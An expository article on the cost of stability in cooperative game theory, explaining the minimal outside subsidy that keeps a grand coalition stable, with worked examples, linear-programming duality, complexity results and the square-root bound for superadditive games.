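# How large a subsidy must be to keep a grand coalition together

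## What a stabilizing subsidy is

In cooperative game theory, the cost of stability is the smallest outside payment that will keep all the members of a joint project together when some of them could do better by leaving as a group. The field studies what groups of people, firms or states can gain by acting together and how they might divide the gain. The outside payer may be a government, a foundation or anyone else who wants the whole group intact, and it pays only if nobody leaves. The payer can use the figure to set a budget, and theorists use it to measure how unstable a group is without the payment.

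### Three hospitals and one machine

Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2018) introduce the idea in *Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game* with an example of three private hospitals that want an X-ray machine. A standard machine costs $5 million and can serve two hospitals, while a more advanced one costs $9 million and can serve all three. Two standard machines would cost $10 million, so the advanced machine is the cheapest way to serve all three hospitals. The hospital managers know this but cannot agree on how to split the $9 million.

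However the three hospitals split the $9 million bill, at least one pair pays $6 million or more. Each hospital belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pair totals add up to twice the bill, or $18 million. A pair paying $6 million would rather buy a standard machine for $5 million. For example, suppose two hospitals pay $2.5 million each and the third pays $4 million. The first two gain nothing by leaving together, but the third and either of the others pay $6.5 million between them, so the third can offer that partner a better deal.

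In the example, the mayor contributes $3 million and each hospital pays $2 million. Each pair then pays $4 million, so no pair would gain by buying its own machine, but half the subsidy would be enough. To keep every pair from gaining by leaving, each pair must pay at most $5 million, the price of a standard machine. The three pair totals then add up to at most $15 million, and since that sum counts every hospital twice, the hospitals together pay at most $7.5 million. The other $1.5 million has to come from outside. With that subsidy, each hospital pays $2.5 million and each pair pays $5 million, so no pair gains by leaving, and neither does a single hospital, which would pay $5 million on its own. With a subsidy of $1.4 million, the hospitals would owe $7.6 million, and at least one pair would pay more than $5 million.

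The mayor's $1.5 million subsidy is more than the $1 million the hospitals save by staying together instead of buying two standard machines. The subsidy is a transfer, so the city as a whole still saves $1 million. But if the mayor were willing to pay only as much as the hospitals save, the group would split.

### Coalitions and the core

The general model consists of players numbered 1 to n and a value for every group of them. Any group S is a coalition, and its value v(S) is the total its members can secure together without the other players. The grand coalition, N, contains all n players, and v(N) is what they earn together before any subsidy.

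The hospitals are sharing a bill, while most of the theory is about sharing a gain, but a bill can be converted into a gain. Let a coalition's value be what its members save by buying together instead of each buying a standard machine. One hospital alone saves nothing, a pair saves $10 million less $5 million, which is $5 million, and all three save $15 million less $9 million, which is $6 million. Each pair must receive at least $5 million of savings, so the three hospitals together must receive at least $7.5 million. They have only $6 million, so the gap is again $1.5 million. Bachrach and colleagues prove that this conversion never changes the subsidy if no group would pay more by buying together than its members would pay separately.

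A list of payments, one to each player, is stable if every coalition receives in total at least its own value. If the members of a coalition S together receive less than its value, v(S), they can leave, collect v(S), give each member what he or she was getting before, and still have something left to share (Resnick, Bachrach and colleagues, 2009, *The Cost of Stability in Network Flow Games*). The core is the set of stable payments that add up to v(N), which the group can afford without a subsidy. The hospitals' core is empty because the cheapest stable payments total $7.5 million, more than v(N).

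In many games with an empty core, the players still create the most value by staying together. A game is superadditive if two separate coalitions never lose total value by merging: v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) whenever S and T have no member in common. The hospitals' game is superadditive, since a pair and a single hospital save $5 million apart and $6 million together, and two single hospitals save nothing apart and $5 million together. The three hospitals save more together than they would if they split up in any way, but no division of those savings is stable.

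*Subsidies, Stability, and Restricted Cooperation in Coalitional Games* (Meir, Rosenschein and Malizia, 2011) gives an example in which three companies can run a joint advertising campaign with a profit of $12 million. Companies A and B could run it without C and make $10 million, and any company advertising alone makes $4 million. A stable payment must give A and B at least $10 million between them and C at least $4 million, so the smallest sufficient subsidy is $2 million, with $5 million each for A and B and $4 million for C. But A and B as a pair, with C on its own, would earn $14 million without a subsidy. The game is therefore not superadditive, and the $2 million only makes up the loss from joining. A sponsor has no reason to pay it unless it has a separate reason for wanting all three companies in one campaign.

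### Simple games and veto players

Many joint undertakings either succeed or fail, such as passing a bill or winning a contract. Game theorists model these as simple games, in which every coalition either wins (value 1) or loses (value 0), adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one, and the grand coalition wins. A veto player is a player who belongs to every winning coalition.

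For simple games there is a quick test of whether a subsidy is necessary at all. The core is non-empty exactly when the game has a veto player, a result that Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, call folklore. The proof takes a few lines:

- Suppose there is a veto player. Give that player the whole prize of 1 and everybody else nothing. Every winning coalition contains the veto player and so already receives 1, and a losing coalition could get nothing by leaving. The payment is stable and costs exactly v(N).
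- Suppose there is no veto player. Then for each player, the coalition of all the others wins, and it must receive at least 1. The whole prize is only 1, so nothing remains for the player left out. This holds for every player in turn, which means that nobody can receive anything, and yet the payments must add up to 1. No such payment exists.

The second argument also shows that in a game with veto players, the other players get nothing in the core and the veto players share everything. Gómez (2003), in *An Extension of the Core Solution Concept*, gives a case in which two people each own a right-hand glove, a third owns a left-hand glove, and only a pair is worth anything. The only core division gives the whole value to the owner of the left-hand glove, so a stable division need not be fair. If one right-hand owner received anything, the left-hand owner could leave with the other and both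 would be better off.

Gómez also uses a classic case with no veto player. Some men are stuck in the desert with a valuable trunk that takes at least two of them to carry out. With two men, each has a veto and any split is stable. With three, nobody has a veto, and every pair must receive at least the trunk's full value. By the same counting as for the hospitals, the three must receive 1.5 times that value between them, so a stable outcome requires a subsidy of half the trunk's value. With n men, the cheapest stable arrangement pays each man half the trunk's value, for a total of n/2 times its value, or five times its value for ten men.

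Large players do not necessarily have vetoes. Meir (2014), in *Mechanisms for Stability and Welfare*, describes four contractors with 2, 5, 8 and 12 trucks who compete for a project that takes at least 10. This is a weighted voting game, a simple game in which a coalition wins when its members' weights reach a quota. It is usually written [2, 5, 8, 12; 10]. The contractor with 12 trucks can do the job alone, and the contractor with 8 can do it with either of the smaller two. No contractor is indispensable, so the core is empty. For the payments to be stable, the 12-truck contractor must receive at least 1, and the contractors with 5 and 8 trucks must together receive at least 1. These two groups do not overlap, so stable payments total at least 2. Paying 1 each to the contractors with 12 and 8 trucks achieves this minimum. Holding all four together therefore takes a subsidy of 1, which equals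 the project's whole profit.

### The subsidized game

A sponsor who wants to keep the grand coalition together offers it a subsidy Δ, which raises its worth from v(N) to v(N) + Δ and leaves the worth of every other coalition unchanged. If all the players stay, they may divide v(N) + Δ however they like. Any who leave get none of the subsidy. The cost of stability is the smallest Δ ≥ 0 for which the subsidized game has a non-empty core.

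As Meir stresses, the subsidy doesn't change which payments are stable, because any smaller group can still get what it could get before. The sponsor only makes a stable payment affordable. The cost of stability is thus the total of the cheapest stable payment minus v(N). Finding it means solving a linear program (a standard type of optimization problem) with one constraint for each coalition.

A large enough subsidy can always keep the grand coalition together. If the sponsor pays every player as much as the most valuable coalition is worth, no group can gain by leaving. In the hospital example, the mayor would buy the advanced machine and also give each hospital $1 million. This would cost $12 million in total, although a subsidy of $1.5 million is enough.

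The subsidy may need to be larger if the companies have already agreed how to divide their money. Suppose the three advertising companies had settled on $3 million for A, $4 million for B and $5 million for C, and the sponsor could only add to those amounts. A and B would need another $3 million to match the $10 million they can make as a pair, even though C would have $1 million more than it could make alone. The subsidy would be $3 million instead of $2 million.

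Games of different sizes can be compared by their stability ratio, (v(N) + cost of stability) / v(N). For the hospitals' savings it is 7.5/6, or 1.25, meaning a subsidy of 25% of what they save together. The ratio doesn't depend on the currency, since doubling every coalition's value also doubles the subsidy, but it does depend on the choice of zero point. Bachrach and colleagues give the example of two players who earn nothing apart and 1 together, and who need no subsidy. If 2 is added to the value of every coalition, each player alone is worth 2 and the pair is worth 3, so a stable payment requires a subsidy of 1. This happens because the extra 2 is counted once for the pair but twice for two players on their own. Anyone applying the ratio therefore has to decide first what the members would have had anyway.

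The calculated subsidy depends on strong assumptions. Members can transfer money among themselves, and each values a unit of it equally. The sponsor knows the value of every possible coalition, of which there are 1,023 with ten players. The sponsor can also tell whether everyone has stayed, and pays nothing if anyone has left. If any of these assumptions fails, the calculated subsidy can be the wrong amount.

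### Origins and names

In a 2003 working paper, Gómez defined the stability ratio as the smallest factor by which v(N) must grow for the core to be non-empty. He described the players as taking out a loan, choosing a stable division of the enlarged total, and then repaying the loan in proportion to their shares. Bejan and Gómez (2009), in *Core extensions for non-balanced TU-games*, developed this into a scheme in which an outside regulator pays a subsidy funded by taxes on individual members. Independently, Bachrach, Meir and colleagues (2009), in *The cost of stability in weighted voting games*, introduced the term "cost of stability" for a model in which the money comes from outside. Later that year, a longer paper by an enlarged team extended the analysis to cooperative games in general.

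*Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games* (Besson Niebles, Bouveret and colleagues, 2025) applies the cost of stability to an association of farmers who share a delivery vehicle. Many of the farmers believed they would do better delivering on their own, and some thought certain other members cost too much to collect from. A local government that wants the association to survive could use the cost of stability to estimate how much support to offer.

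The literature uses "cost of stability" for three different quantities. In *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* and most later work, it means the subsidy alone, as it does above. Some papers add an adjective and use the term for the ratio, as with "multiplicative" in the 2018 article by Bachrach and colleagues and "relative" in Meir and colleagues. The earliest paper of 2009 defined it as the minimal sum of payments, which includes the players' own earnings. Resnick and colleagues formally defined it the same way, although their introduction describes it as the minimal external payment. Meir later conceded that the term had not been the best choice, and preferred "required subsidy ratio" for the ratio.

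The four examples with an empty core come out as follows under each convention.

| Game | v(N) | Subsidy | Total paid out | Stability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hospitals (savings) | $6m | $1.5m | $7.5m | 1.25 |
| Three advertisers | $12m | $2m | $14m | 1.17 |
| Three men and a trunk | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Four contractors | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Misreadings are easiest in simple games. Because v(N) is 1, the total paid out equals the ratio, and the subsidy is that number minus 1. A "cost of stability" of 1.5 for such a game may mean that the sponsor pays half the value of the prize or one and a half times that value.

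## Calculating the smallest sufficient subsidy

The subsidies for the hospitals and for the three men with the trunk came from a counting argument that adds up what every pair must receive and halves the sum, because each player belongs to two pairs. This simple count works only because all the pairs are alike. When coalitions differ in size and value, some affect the subsidy more than others, so each needs its own weight, which linear programming finds.

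In one example, three firms each earn 20 alone, any two earn 80 as a pair, and all three earn 100 together. The game is superadditive because two single firms earn 40 apart and 80 together, while a pair and a single firm earn 100 whether they merge or not. Splitting up therefore can't raise the firms' total earnings above 100, but the core is still empty. Each pair must receive at least 80, and each firm belongs to two of the three pairs, so the firms need at least 3 × 80 / 2 = 120 in total but have only 100.

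### The cheapest stable payment

Write xᵢ for the payment to player i, and x(S) for the total that the members of coalition S receive. The cheapest stable payment solves this program:

- minimize x(N)
- subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

The minimum equals v(N) plus the cost of stability. One of the constraints is for N itself, and it keeps the total from falling below v(N), so the subsidy is never negative. For the three firms there are seven constraints:

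- x₁ ≥ 20, x₂ ≥ 20 and x₃ ≥ 20
- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 80, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 80 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 80
- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 100.

Paying each firm 40 satisfies all seven constraints and costs 120, so a subsidy of 20 is enough. Showing that no smaller subsidy would do requires a lower bound on the total payment, which we can derive from the same constraints.

Give each coalition S a weight δ(S), which may be zero but not negative. Multiply each constraint by its coalition's weight and add up the results:

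Σ δ(S) x(S) ≥ Σ δ(S) v(S)

On the left, player i's payment appears once for every coalition that contains i, multiplied by that coalition's weight. Suppose that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. Then each payment counts exactly once, and the left side is simply the total paid out, x(N). Weights with this property are balanced weights, and each set of them gives a lower bound:

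x(N) ≥ Σ δ(S) v(S)

The search for the best of these bounds is a second linear program, the dual of the first:

- maximize Σ δ(S) v(S)
- subject to the weights being balanced.

The maximum of the second program equals the minimum of the first by the duality theorem of linear programming, so the best lower bound is the exact cost.

For the three firms, give each pair a weight of 1/2 and every other coalition a weight of 0. Each firm belongs to two pairs, so its weights add up to 1. The weighted sum is 40 + 40 + 40 = 120, which equals the total needed to pay each firm 40, so the subsidy is exactly 20 and the stability ratio is 1.2. Paying each firm 40 is also the only stable way to divide 120, because the three pair totals add up to 240 and none may be below 80. Each pair therefore gets exactly 80, which leaves 40 for the third firm.

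The weights can be pictured as shares of a working year. A weight of 1/2 on a pair means that the two firms work together for half the year, and the weights are balanced if every firm works for exactly one year in total. If a pair earned 80 in a full year and 40 in half a year, three firms dividing their time equally between their two partners would earn 120 in total, compared with 100 if all three worked together. The model does not let firms divide their time this way, but each pair can threaten to leave, and a stable payment has to satisfy all three pairs at once.

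Bachrach and colleagues' 2009 version of the dual lets each player's weights add up to at most 1. If no coalition has a negative value, the maximum is the same as when the weights must add up to exactly 1, because any weight a player has left over can go to that player's one-member coalition without lowering the sum.

### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

The core is non-empty exactly when the cheapest stable payment costs v(N). Since that cost equals the largest balanced sum, duality gives a test for the core:

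A game has a non-empty core if and only if Σ δ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N) for all balanced weights.

Olga Bondareva published this theorem in 1963, and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, arrived at it independently. The theorem only separates games with a core from games without one, but the same reasoning also measures how far a game is from having a core. Bachrach and colleagues state the result as a formula for the stability ratio:

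stability ratio = (largest balanced sum of coalition values) / v(N)

The smallest sufficient subsidy is the largest balanced sum minus v(N). Giving the grand coalition a weight of 1 and every other coalition a weight of 0 is balanced and yields v(N), so the largest sum is at least v(N). The ratio of the largest sum to v(N) is 1 when the core is non-empty, but when the core is empty, the largest sum comes from smaller coalitions.

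The simplest balanced weights come from splitting the players into separate groups and giving each group a weight of 1. Superadditivity guarantees that no such split is worth more than v(N). By the theorem, the core is nonempty only if the weighted total is at most v(N) for all balanced weights, including those on overlapping coalitions, so a superadditive game can have an empty core.

For three players, the comparison fits in a short table and needs only the minimal balanced collections. These are sets of coalitions that have balanced weights but would have none if any of the coalitions were removed. Any other balanced weights are a mixture of minimal ones, so their sum cannot exceed the largest sum from a minimal collection.

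| Coalitions with positive weight | Weight on each | Weighted sum for the three firms |
|---|---|---|
| All three firms together | 1 | 100 |
| Three single firms | 1 | 60 |
| A pair and the remaining firm (three versions) | 1 | 100 |
| Three pairs | 1/2 | 120 |

In a superadditive game with three players, only the last row can exceed v(N). No pair is worth more than v(N), so the last row is at most 1.5 times v(N), as Bachrach and colleagues point out. The game with the three men and the trunk reaches that limit. With more players the ratio can be higher, but in superadditive games it never exceeds the square root of n.

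A subsidy of 20, the same as for the three firms, can arise for a different reason. *On the closest balanced game* (Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of four companies that earn 100 together. The first company earns 32 alone, and the other three earn 88 without it. The total paid out must therefore be at least 120, and payments of 32, 34, 34 and 20 satisfy every coalition, so the subsidy is 20. But the four companies could earn 120 with no subsidy if the first one stayed out, just as the three advertisers could earn $14 million if C did. The three firms have no such alternative, so their subsidy is due entirely to overlapping coalitions that could not all leave at once.

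The weights also measure how much the subsidy depends on each coalition's value. If firms 1 and 2 could earn only 74 as a pair instead of 80, the subsidy would fall by half the difference, from 20 to 17. If each firm could earn only 10 alone instead of 20, the subsidy would still be 20, since single firms have a weight of zero. These calculations hold as long as the same weights still give the largest sum. A sponsor with rough estimates of the coalition values should therefore first check those with positive weights.

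### When only the size of a coalition matters

The three firms are interchangeable, so a coalition's value depends only on how many members it has. For games of this kind there is a formula that avoids the linear program altogether. Let v_k be the value of any coalition with k members. Bachrach and colleagues prove that

stability ratio = (n / v(N)) × (the largest value of v_k / k)

The second factor is the highest value per head that any size of coalition can achieve. The proof has two parts:

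- Pay every player this highest value per head. A coalition then receives at least its own value per head for each member, so the payment is stable. It costs n times the highest value per head.
- Now take any stable payment, and let k be the coalition size with the highest value per head. The k lowest-paid players receive on average no more than the average over all n players, so their total is at most k/n of everything paid out. Stability requires that total to be at least v_k. The whole payment must then be at least n × v_k / k, which is what the first payment costs.

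In the example, earnings per firm are 20 for a single firm, 40 in a pair and 33.3 for all three. The highest is 40, so the ratio is (3/100) × 40 = 1.2 and the subsidy is again 20. Savings per hospital are zero for one hospital alone, $2.5 million in a pair and $2 million for all three. Multiplying the highest figure, $2.5 million, by three gives the same $7.5 million as before.

A game of this kind therefore has a non-empty core exactly when no smaller group earns more per head than the grand coalition. The three firms would need no subsidy if a pair earned 66.7 or less. Above that, every extra 1 that each pair can earn adds 1.5 to the subsidy, because each of the three pairs has a weight of 1/2. Even in superadditive games of this kind, where the grand coalition earns the most in total, a smaller group can earn more per head, in which case the players need a subsidy to stay together.

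### Games with many players

In principle, a sponsor could write down all the minimal balanced collections for n players and calculate the weighted sum for each one. The list depends only on the number of players, so it can be reused for any game of the same size. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter generated it for up to seven players in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics of game theory* (2025). But the list grows very fast, from 6 collections for three players to 42 for four, 1,292 for five and 132,422,036 for seven. Bludov and Zuev show in *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections* (2025) that for large n the number approaches 2^(n² − n + 1) / n!.

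The original linear program grows more slowly, with one constraint for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions. Seven players give 127 constraints and twenty give about a million, which a computer can handle. Fifty give more than a thousand trillion. If the coalition values follow no pattern, this growth is unavoidable, because just writing down the game takes a number for every coalition. Most games of practical interest have a much shorter description, such as a list of weights and a quota, or a map of a network. A computer may be able to find the subsidy for these games without going through every coalition.

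Few of the constraints affect the size of the subsidy. A minimal balanced collection contains at most n coalitions, and Meir and colleagues conclude that n coalitions are always enough to prove that a core is empty. They are also enough to prove that no smaller subsidy would work. With ten players, a skeptic can confirm this by checking at most ten of the 1,023 coalitions and their weights. Confirming that a proposed payment is stable is harder, because a single overlooked coalition could make it unstable.

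Searching directly for the most underpaid coalition avoids this problem. For a proposed payment x, the shortfall of a coalition S is v(S) − x(S), the amount by which its value exceeds what its members receive. If the largest shortfall is zero or less, the payment is stable. Otherwise, the payment breaks the constraint for the coalition with the largest shortfall. A separation oracle is a procedure that either confirms that a proposal meets every constraint or finds one that it breaks.

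When players are interchangeable, the coalition with the largest shortfall is easy to find, even if the proposed payments are unequal. Among coalitions of size k, the k lowest-paid players have the largest shortfall. A computer can therefore sort the players by payment and check one coalition of each size, which takes n checks instead of 2ⁿ − 1.

If the separation oracle is quick, the ellipsoid method can solve the whole problem quickly. To test whether a given subsidy is sufficient, the method starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in n dimensions, that is large enough to contain a stable payment within the budget if one exists. It then checks the payment at the center. If that payment breaks a constraint, the constraint rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the method draws a smaller ellipsoid around what remains. Eventually it either finds a stable payment within the budget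 or shrinks the ellipsoid so far that none can exist. The number of rounds depends on the number of players and the number of digits in the values, not on the number of coalitions.

Bachrach and colleagues use this method to prove a general result for games with a short rule for calculating any coalition's value. If a computer can find the largest shortfall for any proposed payment in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), it can also decide in polynomial time whether a given subsidy is enough. It can then narrow down the minimum by trying larger and smaller subsidies.

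The smallest sufficient subsidy can be hard to find even when a short rule gives the coalition values. In a weighted voting game, checking whether a coalition reaches the quota only requires adding its members' weights, yet finding the subsidy is hard when the weights are large numbers. Finding the subsidy is also always at least as hard as deciding whether the core is empty, since a subsidy of zero means that it is not. *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (2023) makes this point for groups that share a bill. Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano (2025), in *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games*, list several classes of games in which deciding whether the core is empty is already hard, including games in which customers share the cost of a traveling salesman's route.

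The ellipsoid method is slow in practice despite its theoretical guarantee, so *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026), a paper on dividing value among creators, also uses constraint generation. This method solves the linear program with only a few of its constraints, looks for a coalition that the resulting payment leaves short, adds that coalition's constraint and solves again. For the three firms, it could start with the constraints for single firms and the grand coalition, then proceed as follows.

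| Round | Payments to firms 1, 2 and 3 | Total | Most aggrieved coalition | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 20, 20 | 100 | Firms 2 and 3 | 40 |
| 2 | 20, 60, 20 | 100 | Firms 1 and 3 | 40 |
| 3 | 20, 20, 60 | 100 | Firms 1 and 2 | 40 |
| 4 | 40, 40, 40 | 120 | None | 0 |

For the first three rounds, the firms seem to need no subsidy. A program with some constraints missing gives a total that is either too low or exactly right, so a sponsor who stops early may offer too little. The same can happen if the search overlooks an aggrieved coalition. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026) avoids this by solving a separate optimization problem to find the most aggrieved coalition exactly. The searches in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* are approximate or rely on prompting a language model, and some of the methods Camacho and colleagues describe check only a random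 sample of coalitions.

If the search is exact, a sponsor who runs out of time can still put an upper limit on the subsidy. If the most aggrieved coalition is short by d, raising every player's pay by d makes the payment stable, because every coalition has at least one member and so receives at least d more. The true minimum therefore lies between the current total and that total plus n × d. After the first round in the table, this range is 100 to 220.

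## The square-root bound when merging never loses value

If merging never loses value, a sponsor can bound the subsidy without solving the linear program or knowing most of the coalition values. In a superadditive game with n players, the smallest stable payment is at most √n times v(N). This bound is about 3.2 times v(N) for ten players and 10 times v(N) for a hundred.

### Games in which merging can lose value

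A game is monotone if a coalition never loses value when a new member joins, as is true of every simple game. In a monotone game, no coalition is worth more than v(N), so the sponsor can keep everyone in the grand coalition by paying each player v(N). This costs n times v(N), so monotonicity alone guarantees that the stability ratio is at most n.

Bachrach and colleagues reach this limit with a game in which any player can win alone. If each of ten contractors could complete a project without help, each would have to receive the project's whole profit, and the sponsor would have to add nine times that profit. More generally, if any k of the n players can win, the formula for interchangeable players gives a ratio of n/k. With k = 2, the ratio is n/2, as in the example of the men with the trunk.

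In games that aren't monotone, the number of players doesn't limit the ratio of the smallest stable payment to what the grand coalition earns. In another example from the same paper, player 1 earns 100 alone but adds nothing to any group, players 2 and 3 earn 1 as a pair, and all three together earn 1. A stable payment must give player 1 at least 100 and the other two at least 1 between them, so the ratio is 101 with three players.

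The ten contractors, the ten men with a trunk and these three players would all earn more in separate groups than together, and in each case the subsidy equals the difference. Superadditivity rules out any such gain from splitting up. In a simple game, it means that any two winning coalitions share at least one member, since two with no common member would be worth 2 apart and only 1 after merging. *On α-roughly weighted games* (Freixas and Kurz, 2011) uses the standard name "proper" for these games and describes them as the voting games that real institutions use most. For example, in a parliament where a bill needs more than half of the votes, any two majorities have a member in common.

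### Why only overlapping coalitions count

Shapley proved in 1967 that in a superadditive game, some set of balanced weights reaches the largest balanced sum using only coalitions where every two share a member, so we only need to consider weights of this kind to find that sum.

The proof that Bachrach and colleagues gave in 2009 moves weight from separate coalitions to their union. Suppose that S and T have no member in common and that both have positive weight. Let ε be the smaller of the two weights. Subtract ε from the weight of S and from the weight of T, and add ε to the weight of S ∪ T. Each member of S or T loses ε from one coalition and gains it back from the union, so the weights are still balanced. The sum changes by

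ε × (v(S ∪ T) − v(S) − v(T))

which is never negative in a superadditive game.

One such shift might create a new pair of separate coalitions, so the argument needs a stopping point. This is a choice of balanced weights that, among all those giving the largest sum, has the largest value of Σ δ(S)|S|², where |S| is the number of members of S. If two separate coalitions with s and t members still had positive weight, another shift would raise this value by 2stε, because (s + t)² exceeds s² + t² by 2st. The value is already as large as possible, so no such pair can remain.

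For example, suppose four firms sit around a table and each of the four neighboring pairs has a weight of 1/2. Firms 1 and 2 are separate from firms 3 and 4, so the weight of both pairs can move to the grand coalition. The same is true of the other two pairs, firms 2 and 3 and firms 4 and 1. All the weight ends up on the grand coalition, so these four pairs can't force a subsidy. With three firms, any two pairs overlap and the weight can't move, which is why the three firms that earn 100 together need a subsidy of 20.

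### The counting argument

Take balanced weights on overlapping coalitions that give the largest sum. Since no coalition is worth more than v(N),

stability ratio = Σ δ(S) v(S) / v(N) ≤ Σ δ(S)

It remains to show that the total weight on the right, W for short, is at most √n. There are two cases:

- **Some coalition T with positive weight has at most √n members.** For each member of T, add up the weights of the coalitions that contain that member. Each member contributes exactly 1, because the weights are balanced, so the result is |T|. Every coalition with positive weight overlaps T, so its weight appears in this count at least once. Therefore W ≤ |T| ≤ √n.
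- **Every coalition with positive weight has more than √n members.** Do the same count for all n players, which gives n. Each coalition's weight now appears once for every member it has, which is more than √n times. Therefore √n × W < n, and W is less than √n.

So the subsidy in a superadditive game is never more than (√n − 1) times v(N).

The same two counts give a sharper bound when the coalition sizes are known. If the smallest coalition with positive weight has k members, the first count gives W ≤ k and the second gives W ≤ n/k, so W can be close to √n only when k is. With 100 players, the ratio can approach 10 only if this coalition has about ten members. If it has four, the ratio is at most 4, because every other coalition with positive weight includes at least one of those four players. If it has fifty, the ratio is at most 2, because each player's pay helps to satisfy many coalitions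 at once.

### Games that come close to the bound

To come close to √n, a game needs winning coalitions of about √n members each. Any two of these coalitions must overlap, and every player must belong to the same number of them. Finite projective planes have this pattern. A projective plane of order q has q² + q + 1 points and the same number of "lines". Each line contains q + 1 points, each point is on q + 1 lines, and any two lines meet in exactly one point. Such planes exist whenever q is a prime or a power of a prime.

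A plane defines a game in which the points are the players and a coalition wins if it contains a whole line. Any two lines meet, so any two winning coalitions overlap and the game is superadditive. Richardson studied games of this kind in 1956, according to *Weighted and Roughly Weighted Simple Games* (2009).

The smallest case is the Fano plane, with q = 2 and seven players. The smallest winning coalitions are seven triples:

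- {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {1, 6, 7}
- {2, 4, 6} and {2, 5, 7}
- {3, 4, 7} and {3, 5, 6}

Any two of these triples have exactly one player in common, and each player belongs to three of them. A stable payment must give every triple at least 1, so the seven triples' payments sum to at least 7. That sum counts each player's pay three times, so the players must receive at least 7/3 in total. Paying each player 1/3 gives every triple exactly 1 and totals 7/3, so the stability ratio is exactly 7/3, or about 2.33, while √7 is about 2.65. The sponsor has to add 4/3 of the prize, which is more than the prize itself, even though no two separate groups could both win.

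A seven-player game decided by simple majority needs a much smaller subsidy. Any four players can win, so the ratio is 7/4. Both games have 64 winning coalitions out of 128, but in the Fano game some coalitions of three win and some coalitions of four lose. Its winning triples need the fewest players to break away, and they are the hardest to buy off because each player belongs to only a few of them.

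No superadditive game with seven players has a higher ratio than the Fano game's 7/3. If the smallest coalition with positive weight has one or two members, the ratio is at most 2, and if it has three or more, the ratio is at most 7/3. Similarly, for any projective plane of order q, summing over the lines gives a ratio of q + 1/(q + 1), which equals n/(q + 1), and the two counts show that no superadditive game with the same number of players has a higher ratio.

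| Order of the plane | Players | Size of a line | Stability ratio | √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 13 | 4 | 3.25 | 3.61 |
| 5 | 31 | 6 | 5.17 | 5.57 |
| 7 | 57 | 8 | 7.13 | 7.55 |

Bachrach and colleagues show that the ratio always lies between √n − 1 and √n. In fact, it falls short of √n by less than 1/2. This gap becomes negligible compared with √n as the number of players grows, so no formula that grows more slowly than √n could replace the bound. When no plane has exactly as many points as there are players, it is enough to take the largest plane that fits and add players who contribute nothing. For instance, adding three such players to the seven-player Fano game gives a ten-player game whose ratio is still 7/3.

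The size of the minimal winning coalitions, those that would lose if any member left, can limit the ratio even when there are many players. *Looms* (2023), a paper on overlapping families of sets, uses a theorem by Füredi about families in which every set has exactly r members. The theorem implies that the ratio is at most r − 1 + 1/r for a superadditive simple game in which every minimal winning coalition has r members. This bound is 3/2 for pairs and 7/3 for triples. A thousand-player game whose minimal winning coalitions are all triples therefore has a ratio no higher than that of the seven-player Fano game.

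### When only the size of a coalition matters

The ratio can't grow with √n if the players are interchangeable. Bachrach and colleagues prove that a superadditive game in which only size matters has a ratio of at most 2 − 2/(n + 1), which is below 2 for any number of players. By the earlier formula for such games, the ratio is (n / v(N)) × (v_k / k), where k is the coalition size with the highest value per head. Again there are two cases:

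- **The coalition has more than half of the players.** Then k is at least (n + 1)/2. Since v_k is at most v(N), the ratio is at most n/k, and therefore at most 2n/(n + 1). This is the same number as 2 − 2/(n + 1).
- **The coalition has at most half of the players.** Then the n players contain m separate groups of size k, where m is n/k rounded down and is at least 2. By superadditivity, v(N) is at least m × v_k, so the ratio is at most (n/k)/m. Since n/k is less than m + 1, this is less than 1 + 1/m, and so less than 3/2. With three or more players, 3/2 is within the bound. With two players, k is 1 and the ratio is 1.

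Simple majority with an odd number of players reaches the bound. The smallest winning coalition has (n + 1)/2 members, so the ratio is 2n/(n + 1), which is 3/2 with three players, 5/3 with five and about 1.98 with 101. With an even number, a majority needs one player more than half, so the ratio is below the bound. For example, four players need three votes, which gives a ratio of 4/3, while the bound is 8/5.

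In 2009, Bachrach and colleagues had proved only that the ratio is at most 2, but their proof shows that paying every player twice an equal share of v(N) is always stable in a superadditive game where a coalition's value depends only on its size. The sponsor can set these payments without knowing what any smaller coalition could earn.

Interchangeable players need so much less because whether a group wins depends only on its size. If a group of at most half the players could win, a separate group of the same size could win too, which superadditivity forbids. In the Fano game, some triples can win because it matters which three players they contain. All seven players have the same position and receive the same pay, yet the ratio is 7/3, so a sponsor should be wary of using the smaller bound for interchangeable players just because the players are about equally strong.

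### Exact worst cases for few players

The √n bound is noticeably too high for small groups. The true maximum for three players is the 3/2 already found, and listing every possible pattern of overlapping coalitions gives the maximum for four and five players. The results below were calculated for this report, not taken from a paper.

To find the worst case, it is enough to consider simple games. The ratio of any superadditive game is at most the total weight on some pairwise overlapping coalitions, and the simple game in which exactly those coalitions and their supersets win has a ratio at least that high. Making more coalitions win can only raise the ratio, because each adds a constraint. The worst case therefore occurs among the maximal families, to which no coalition can be added without creating a pair that doesn't overlap.

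According to *Examples, counterexamples, and structure in bounded width algebras* (2019), an overlapping family is maximal exactly when, for every group of players, it contains either that group or the group of all the others. A weighted voting game meets this condition if its weights are whole numbers with an odd total and the quota is the smallest majority of that total. In *Counting self-dual monotone Boolean functions*, Pawelski and Szepietowski (2023) list 4 maximal families for three players, 12 for four and 81 for five.

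With three players, three of the four families each have a single player who decides everything. That player has a veto, so the ratio is 1. The fourth family is simple majority, with a ratio of 3/2.

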